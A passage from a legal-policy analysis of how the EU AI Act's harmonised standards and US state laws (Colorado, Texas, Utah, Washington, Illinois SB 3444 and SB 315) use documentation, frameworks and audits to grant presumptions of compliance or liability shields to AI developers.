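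A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to the standard itself under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, by explaining to the Commission why the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can then keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, providers can no longer rely on the standard to show compliance and have to do so another way, though not every system built to the standard becomes unlawful. Competitors and rejected job applicants cannot lodge a formal objection, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act.

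Article 82 goes further and applies even to high-risk systems that comply with the Act. If the authority finds that such a system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the provider or other responsible company to remove the risk. It first consults the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

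The ranking software might pass every test in the standards and still push down applicants from one district, because of a pattern that no standard required the company to look for. Under Article 82, the authority could order a redesign. Since the software complied, the order would not be based on an infringement, so the company should avoid a fine unless it disobeyed. It would still have to pay for the redesign, and its customers might have to stop using the product in the meantime. Other laws would determine whether the rejected applicants could claim damages over a compliant product.

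### The PIP breast implants

Both Article 79 and Article 82 depend on an authority having a reason to investigate. Good paperwork can keep such a reason from emerging for years, as it did with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system and design documents, and from 1997 PIP paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It examined the quality system and the documents but did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records.

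PIP's documents described a medical-grade gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

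Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the company would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to carry out its duties. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier must pay them.

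National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

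Legally, the fraudulent implants had no presumption of conformity, because they did not match the approved design. In practice, the certificate and the CE marking protected PIP for years, since they gave hospitals and authorities little reason to open an implant. An AI provider could commit the same fraud more easily by documenting one model and deploying another, because it would have no physical materials to hide.

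After the scandal, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The AI Act has no such rule, but its Annex VII requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run further tests during them. The July amendment improved matters by extending these audits to AI inside regulated products. But the hiring tool in the earlier example does not need a notified body, so an authority would probably learn of a discrepancy only from a complaint, a whistleblower or an accident.

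### The state of the standards

The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, due by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, only the quality management standard was ready for companies to rely on.

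Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, and another 35 under development. Most of the published standards carry no presumption of conformity under the Act, including one that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

The most important missing standard is probably the one on risk management, since Article 9 shapes what a provider tests and which risks it accepts. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment only in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment the same month, about eight months late, and is listed for publication on 12 January 2027. The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment about 15 months late and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027.

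EN 18286 was published in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard is adopted on schedule and published as quickly, providers will be able to rely on it from about the start of September 2027. That would leave them three months before the first high-risk rules apply, which is very little time to redesign a product. Any further delay could leave them without a presumption of conformity for logging when those rules take effect.

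The legislators cited the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers without following any standard. The exemption will matter little for software that changes every few months, although providers and authorities may well disagree about which updates are significant. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

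Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, so providers of these models have nothing stronger than the code of practice to show compliance.

### Private committees and public rights

Standards for AI touch on how people may treat one another, whereas a standard for ladders mostly settles engineering questions. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, and Article 10 requires them to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Someone has to decide how far hiring software's rejection rates for men and women may differ. If a standard gives a figure, a private committee has decided something that people would expect a parliament or a court to decide. If it prescribes only a procedure, each company picks its own figure and may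 then claim that following the procedure settles the matter.

Critics also object to how the committees work. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and experts usually take part at their own or their employer's expense, which favours large companies over charities and trade unions. People usually have to pay to read the finished standards. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit groups access to harmonised standards they had requested. It held that the public interest required this because such standards form part of EU law.

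The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, received a complaint about the AI standards from someone who had questioned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

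Defenders of the system reply that the standards bodies' decisions are not final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard and submits its reference for publication only if the standard accurately reflects the Act. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards are late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Article 82 protects people whose rights a compliant AI system endangers. Defenders can also fairly point out that neither judges nor the Commission's small staff could easily write test methods for dozens of kinds of software.

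The haste of the past year weakens this reply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" procedure for the delayed AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. A charity might correctly point out that a bias test misses disabled applicants, but companies could still use the flawed test to gain a presumption of conformity until the next version appeared. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard or by restricting the reference. That would cause another delay, and the Commission is already under pressure to have the standards ready by December 2027.

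The critics' case is strongest where a standard sets a limit on acceptable harm to people's rights, and weaker where it prescribes how to measure that harm, because measurement is a technical skill and an authority can still dispute what the company did with the result. A committee could prescribe only the measurement method and state in the standard's annex that the standard does not cover the choice of limit. Article 40 would then give no presumption of conformity on that choice, and the company selling hiring software would have to defend its own limit to the authority.

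## Writing documentation defences into American statutes

American legislatures have nothing like the EU's harmonised standards to refer to, so a state that wants to reward documentation has to write the conditions into the statute. Texas and Utah have such laws in force. Colorado passed the most elaborate one in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The other proposals, in state legislatures and in Congress, differ in what they require of a company beyond producing documentation.

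### Colorado's presumption and defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Because people can disagree about what care is reasonable, the act offered a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken it.

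A developer earned the presumption by giving deployers documentation on the system's purpose, training data, testing and known limitations, and publishing a summary on its website. If it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it also had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, notify the people affected and report any discrimination it discovered.

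The reporting duty made this presumption more demanding than most documentation defences, since a company that found discrimination and did not report it would lose the presumption. The act also made it somewhat safer for companies to be candid in their assessments. The attorney general could demand them, but the state's open records law did not apply to them, and handing them over did not waive legal privilege.

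The drafting had a circular flaw. A company was presumed to have used reasonable care if it "complied with this section", but the same section contained the duty to use reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a company had to prove reasonable care to be presumed to have used it. A court would probably have read the condition as covering only the documentation and reporting duties, but a drafter can avoid the problem by listing the subsections a company must comply with to qualify for the presumption.

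To use the separate affirmative defence, the company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework. The act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations, so a company relying on the named frameworks needed both. Another framework could qualify on its own if it was at least as strict as the act. The rule on deployers' risk programmes joined the same two documents with "or". The difference may have been a drafting error, but a cautious company would have had to plan for the stricter reading.

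Suppose a lender's internal review found that its credit model was rejecting older applicants without good reason. If the lender fixed the model and proved that it followed the frameworks, it would have a defence against the attorney general. Neither protection applied to claims by anyone else, so a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law and might use the review as evidence.

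### Why Colorado dropped both

When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators tried twice to reform it but only postponed it to 30 June 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Polis created a working group in October 2025, and that the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word.

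Outside pressure grew in the meantime. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump singled out the Colorado act as an example of excessive state regulation. The AI developer x.AI sued in federal court to block the act, and the state attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. The replacement passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

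The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI persuades the court to block it too. It contains no duty of reasonable care, so a presumption of reasonable care would have had no purpose. It mostly imposes duties where it is clear whether a company has complied. Developers must document their systems for deployers. Deployers must tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data. They must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

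Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe this as a move from "papering defenses" to carrying out clear rules, and think the loss of the affirmative defence matters less than it seems because clearer duties reduce the need for one. This explains the end of the presumption well but is less convincing for the defence, which rewarded companies for finding their own violations. Under the new act, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation where a cure seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that never tests its system gets the same 60 days as one that tests every month. This opportunity to cure ends in 2030.

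The new act states twice that complying with it is no defence to breaking other laws, but documentation can still reduce a developer's liability. In a discrimination suit under state law, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A developer therefore gains by documenting a narrow set of uses. But a manual that rules out hiring will not protect a developer whose sales staff pitch the product to recruiters. This is good drafting because the court compares the document with what the company did.

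The attorney general's office may not have time to make many such comparisons on its own initiative. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Texas: discovering the violation

Law firms often describe the Texas act as giving a defence to any company that complies with NIST's framework. Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026) does so, as does Fryc. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through one of four routes:

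- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework

NIST compliance therefore matters only for the fourth route. A company that has never read the profile has a defence if its red team finds the violation, but even close compliance with the profile provides no defence under this provision if the company never notices the violation. The profile is a supplement for generative AI, so a company with a conventional credit-scoring model would more naturally use another framework, such as NIST's main one.

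Colorado required a company to discover and cure the violation, whereas Texas requires only that the company discover it. Read literally, the Texas provision would protect a company that found a violation and continued it. A court might reject that reading because the act's stated purposes include protecting people from known risks, but the legislature could have settled the point by adding two words. The provision also does not specify whether the discovery must come before the attorney general's notice of violation.

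Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that this right to cure does not expire. Because a company can wait for notice before curing a violation, the discovery defence is most valuable for violations that cannot be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

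The defence also fits poorly with the act's prohibitions, most of which require intent when they apply to private companies. A company may not build or use AI intending to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. The lender whose model turned away older applicants by accident would therefore not need a defence in Texas. A company that meant to discriminate would already know this before it ran any test. The defence could still help a large company whose managers did not know what one team was doing. It could also matter for rules that do not depend on intent, such as the requirement to get consent before capturing biometric data.

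Texas also has a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". A company does not have to do anything to qualify for it, and the chapter does not mention reasonable care anywhere else. The presumption looks like a remnant of an earlier, broader bill.

Companies don't have to file anything in advance. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. Most of these can be "high-level", and the company can write them after the complaint. But to prove that it discovered a violation by testing, the company will need dated test records, so the defence gives companies a reason to keep them.

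### Utah: following a filed policy

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and regulates chatbots that offer something like therapy. The bill's own summary announces "rebuttable presumptions", but the operative text creates an affirmative defence. The supplier must prove that it:

- created, maintained and implemented a written policy
- kept records of the models and training data it used, its handling of user data and its continuing work on safety
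- filed the policy with the state
- complied with every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation

The policy must state the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits, and describe 15 procedures. These include involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and putting users' safety ahead of engagement or profit. The supplier must also describe how it tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This requirement is closer to a safety threshold than anything in the Colorado or Texas acts, although there is no agreed measure of the risk of ordinary therapy.

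Filing gives the state a copy of the policy that the supplier cannot quietly rewrite after an incident. The division that receives it (in this part of Utah's code, ordinarily the Division of Professional Licensing) must provide a way to file and may charge a fee. The section does not require anyone to read or approve the policy.

The last condition is strict enough that a supplier that promised quarterly safety reviews and missed one could lose the defence in a case unrelated to those reviews. Suppliers therefore have a reason to promise as little as the 15 headings allow, and the statute leaves them considerable room to do so. For example, it requires "regular, objective reviews" but sets no frequency and accepts internal audits. Filing revisions is optional, but a supplier that improves its crisis procedure without filing the new version may no longer be complying with the policy on file.

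The defence applies only to actions under Utah's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed professions, such as a claim that the chatbot is practising therapy without a licence. It does not protect a supplier from the fines of up to $2,500 per violation that the state's consumer protection division can impose for selling users' health information or hiding advertising in a conversation. It also does not affect a damages claim by a family whose child was harmed. The policy may be worth the effort for a supplier worried mainly about licensing. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* reproduces the section's original wording.

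### Proposals in the states and Congress

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) resembled Colorado's first act but added a presumption of conformity much like the EU's. If a high-risk system conformed to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, "or parts thereof", courts would have had to presume that it met the bill's "related requirements". A developer that met those requirements would also have been presumed to have used reasonable care. Conformity with one framework could therefore have established the first presumption and, through it, the second, and an opponent might have had to rebut both.

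The bill copied the EU's presumption but not the Commission's review of each standard or the annex that ties a standard's clauses to the law, so judges would have had to work out which parts of NIST's framework related to which parts of the bill. An amendment described in the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2157* (2026) would have added the EU AI Act to the list of frameworks and extended the presumption to the whole chapter, but the House never considered it. The bill cleared one committee in January but went back to the Rules Committee on 19 February and died there, as LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026) records.

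Four bills would shield developers from product liability suits in return for a data sheet: Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792. If the sheet were weak, injured people would bear the loss. The developer would have to send the sheet to the attorney general, and test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". According to Fryc, the sheet would also have to cover the system's intended uses and what the developer did about the risks it found. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

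These bills require more than filing documents, because the developer must have done the testing. But almost every condition refers to "industry best practices", which lets the industry influence the standard for its own liability. All four bills were pending when Fryc surveyed them this spring. The Maryland and Vermont sessions have since ended, so any bill that did not pass there would have to be reintroduced. The current Illinois legislature sits until January 2027.

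Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in Congress in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity from civil claims over errors its product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which summarises how it trained and evaluated the model and where the model fails, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to warn professionals about known limitations and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

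The RISE Act relies on professionals to catch a model's errors. A doctor who knows that a model misreads certain scans can check those scans, and a patient can still sue the doctor for negligence. These safeguards justify immunity better than publication alone, but only for errors a competent professional could catch. If the model invents a plausible drug interaction that is not on the model card, the patient might be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

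### The drafting choices compared

| Rule and status | What the company must write | Who receives it | Must the company follow it? | Whose claims it affects | How the company loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, presumption (repealed May 2026) | Developers: system documentation and a public summary. Deployers: a risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers and the public; the attorney general on request | Deployers must implement their programme | Attorney general only | Missing a required document or report, or rebuttal |
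| Colorado 2024, defence (repealed May 2026) | Evidence of discovery, cure and compliance with a framework | The attorney general, once the company raises the defence | Yes | Attorney general only | Failing to cure, or not complying with a framework |
| Texas (in force) | Nothing specified, though test records would prove discovery | The attorney general on demand, after a complaint | Substantially, if relying on internal review | Attorney general only | Not discovering the violation by a listed route |
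| Utah (in force) | A policy with 15 procedures, plus development records | The state division | Yes, every requirement | Actions over unlawful or unprofessional conduct | Any departure from the filed policy, or missing records |
| Washington HB 2157 (died February 2026) | System documentation, a risk policy and impact assessments | Mainly deployers | Yes | Civil actions under the bill | Not following the framework, or rebuttal |
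| Data-sheet bills (pending in spring 2026) | A data sheet on uses, data, risks and red-teaming | The attorney general | Testing must match industry best practice | Product liability claimants | No data sheet, or inadequate testing |
| RISE Act (not enacted) | A model card, a specification and warnings for professionals | The public and professional users | No express requirement | Claims over errors in professional use | Recklessness, misconduct or late updates |

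The two laws in force affect only particular actions by public authorities. The proposals that would limit injured people's claims, including Illinois SB 3444, have not passed.

### Frameworks with no pass mark

Colorado, Texas and Washington relied on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, neither of which sets a level of safety that a product must reach. NIST published its framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies the risks in its own setting, chooses how to measure them and decides what to do about the results. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate.

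Suppose two employers use AI to screen job applicants. Each appoints a responsible manager, chooses a fairness measure, tests the software every quarter and records the results. The first will stop using the software if women's selection rate falls below 95% of men's, and the second only if it falls below 60%. Both can plausibly claim to have followed NIST's framework. A statute that treats following the framework as evidence of reasonable care would protect both equally, even though they tolerate different levels of the disparity that discrimination law addresses.

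An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, which makes the standard look easier to apply. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, but does not show that a particular product is accurate or fair. Washington's bill confused management systems with products when it referred to AI systems "in conformity with" these documents, since both mainly describe how an organisation should behave.

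The Texas act's phrase "substantially complies" is also hard to apply. According to Baker Botts, the Generative AI Profile recommends more than 400 actions. One company might take 350 of them but skip adversarial testing, while another takes 150 that include every test relevant to its product. The first company has taken more of the recommended actions, but the second is probably safer. A court would have to decide which actions mattered, and the profile has no scoring method.

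Colorado and Texas also referred to the "latest" or "most recent" version without saying which date determines the version that applies. If NIST revises its framework between the violation and the trial, a company could argue for whichever version suits it. The state also gives up some control over its own law, because federal officials can change the framework. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from it. Such a revision could change the legal test in a state that relies on the framework to prevent discrimination.

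Most of the proposals also do not say who decides whether another framework counts as "recognised". Fryc notes that New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate acceptable standards. Colorado's first act included a similar power. Without such a power, a company learns whether its framework qualifies only when it is defending a lawsuit.

Supporters of these frameworks can fairly reply that a legislature could not write one error limit that suits mortgage lending, cancer screening and school admissions, and that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. Washington's AI task force used NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 as its baseline model of governance in its final report this July, according to PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' association. That is a sensible use of them, because advice on running a company well can be open-ended, but a liability rule has to produce a yes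 or a no. Without any statute, a judge can consider the same framework as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on how the company used it.

A drafter who wants to keep the flexibility can add conditions that a court can check. Colorado's defence required the company to have found and fixed the particular violation, so framework compliance alone was never enough. Utah requires the company to have followed its own filed policy. A statute could combine both by requiring each employer in the example to file its chosen limit in advance and stop using the software when a test result crosses it. The employer with the 60% limit would then have to defend that number openly, and the statute could provide that following a framework creates no presumption that the number was reasonable.

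## Two Illinois bills compared: immunity for publishing, and audits without immunity

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered two bills that relied on almost the same documents: a published safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. SB 3444 would have made developers that produced these documents immune from lawsuits over the worst disasters. SB 315, which became law in July, requires the documents and an annual outside audit but offers no immunity.

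### The immunity in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February. Cutinello, who covered a Senate hearing on the bill for the Daily Line, called it an OpenAI initiative. It applied to anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cited a Wired report that the bill would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

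Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that met the conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms". The immunity wasn't limited to particular claimants, so it would apparently have applied to claims by the state as well as by bereaved families. The harm had to include at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

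Under these thresholds, if a model helped someone make a weapon that killed 60 people, their families could have sued the developer for ordinary carelessness, but if the weapon killed 160, the developer could have claimed immunity. The developer would therefore have had an interest in proving that its model had hurt more people. Legislators who fear that one enormous claim could bankrupt a developer can instead cap the damages, which would still leave victims some compensation.

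The bill made publishing a condition of immunity but did not otherwise require it. A developer that ignored the bill would have broken no rule and would have faced the same lawsuits as before. It is therefore hard to support the bill's transparency provisions while rejecting its liability provisions.

### How little the conditions required

A developer had to publish the two documents and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to follow its safety protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model.

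Suppose a developer promises to test its model for help with biological weapons before release, and to monitor users after release for attempts to build them. It runs every test and releases the model. Three months later it disbands the monitoring team to save money, and a user then builds a weapon with the model's help and kills 120 people. The developer would have met both of the bill's documentary conditions, because the bill required the protocol to describe monitoring after release but did not require the developer to carry it out.

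The families could then have won only if the developer had been reckless, which generally means that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Disbanding the team might have been careless but not reckless. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying the bill set the bar "very low" because fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. Courts have not yet settled whether building frontier AI counts as highly dangerous. Even if it doesn't, an injured person would ordinarily have to prove only carelessness.

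The protocol could be vague, because for each danger threshold the developer had to give only an "illustrative summary" of the actions it "may" take. If the developer wrote that it might delay a release after an alarming test result, it could release the model immediately and still follow the protocol. The developer also had to state "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could comply by stating that it would use none.

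A developer that redacted either document did not have to keep the original text or explain what it had removed, so a reader could not have known whether a redaction hid a valuable technique or an embarrassing result.

A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". The earlier evaluation did not have to be public, and the developer would have made this judgement before running the tests most likely to reveal a difference. Because the standard was reasonableness, a court could have questioned the judgement, but only after a disaster had occurred.

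The bill's ban on false statements applied only to a certification that some developers would have had to file with the attorney general about an agreement with a federal agency, and the bill set no penalty for a false certification. The ban did not cover the protocol or the transparency report. The families could have argued that a false report did not meet the bill's requirement to summarise test results, and other laws against deception would still have applied.

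### Immunity through other governments' rules

A developer could also satisfy SB 3444 through another regime, such as by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU's code of practice. A developer that did this needed only to have "produced" a protocol like the one in the bill, so it apparently did not have to publish the protocol or issue a transparency report.

The code would therefore have had more legal effect in Illinois than in Europe, where following it creates no presumption of conformity and does not block claims for damages. Of the five developers that Wired named, all but Meta had already signed the safety chapter, which was the only chapter relevant to the bill. A claimant could have argued that signing a voluntary code with a right to opt out is not an agreement "to be bound", but the drafters evidently had the code in mind.

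A more serious drafting problem was that the clause treated the developer as having complied with all of subsection (a), which contained both the documentary conditions and the exclusion for reckless or intentional harm. Under a literal reading, a developer that had agreed to the EU requirements might have been immune even if it was reckless. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by referring only to paragraphs (1) and (2), as they did in the exemption for similar models.

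The second route required the developer to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and to let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market. This would have been the most demanding route, since someone outside the company could have tested the model. However, the immunity did not depend on the results. If the agency found a model dangerous and the developer released it anyway, the families could have used the finding to prove recklessness, assuming the literal reading of subsection (a) failed.

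A third clause covered developers that complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A developer that followed California's SB 53, which itself grants no immunity, might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois.

OpenAI had already proposed the first two routes in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from its chief global affairs officer to California's governor. Lehane asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent requirements, and that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need access to sensitive information and national security expertise.

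That is a good reason for a state not to repeat a federal evaluation, but a poor reason to stop injured people from suing, because neither a federal evaluation nor a signed EU commitment compensates anyone hurt in Illinois. Lehane's letter asked only for relief from state requirements, whereas SB 3444 used the same two routes to remove liability for deaths and injuries.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

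In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. According to Tolomia, she warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

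Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". He objected that developers would gain near-total protection from claims over extreme events by meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time.

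OpenAI changed its position in May. In new written testimony, Niedermeyer stated that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report by the newsletter Transformer, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement.

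The explanation isn't convincing. Only the safe harbour gave the bill's documents any legal significance, and without it the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI may have mainly wanted states to recognise federal and European rules, as its 2025 letter suggests, but it still chose to support a bill that did so by granting immunity.

SB 3444 has not reached a floor vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February, then moved its committee deadline to 27 March and then to 24 April. It has been back in the Assignments committee since May. Legislators could still revive it before their term ends in January 2027, but its most prominent supporter has disowned its main provision.

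### What SB 315 requires

In the same week that OpenAI disavowed the safe harbour, Transformer reported that the company had joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a successor to SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The enacted version has no provision on harm to children.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 3444. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It aims to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

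| | SB 3444 (not enacted) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developers publish one if they want immunity | Large developers must publish one from 2028 |
| Following the framework | Only before release | At all times |
| Modified models | No documents if the developer foresees no material difference | A new transparency report for every substantial modification |
| Redactions | No explanation needed | The developer must describe and justify them, and keep the full text for five years |
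| False statements | A ban covering one certification | A ban covering catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with the framework |
| Outside check | Optional | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Injured people's claims | Barred for critical harms unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Unaffected |

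The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, an executive who sincerely believed that a model was safe, but had not looked at the test results, would probably not qualify. The exception protects companies that honestly report a result that later turns out to be wrong, but it protects candour much less than immunity from lawsuits would.

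The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. During 2027, developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. California already requires a framework from companies of this size, which makes the delay less important. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to start from the documents they prepared for California and New York, and to look for an auditor before 2028.

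The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

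The auditor checks whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In the earlier example, an auditor would probably notice that a company had promised to monitor its users and then disbanded the team. But if the company had never promised adequate monitoring, the audit might find nothing wrong.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Under the act, the attorney general also gets only a redacted copy, even on request. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but failing to follow the framework does. The attorney general therefore has a good starting point for a case if the auditor describes a material deviation.

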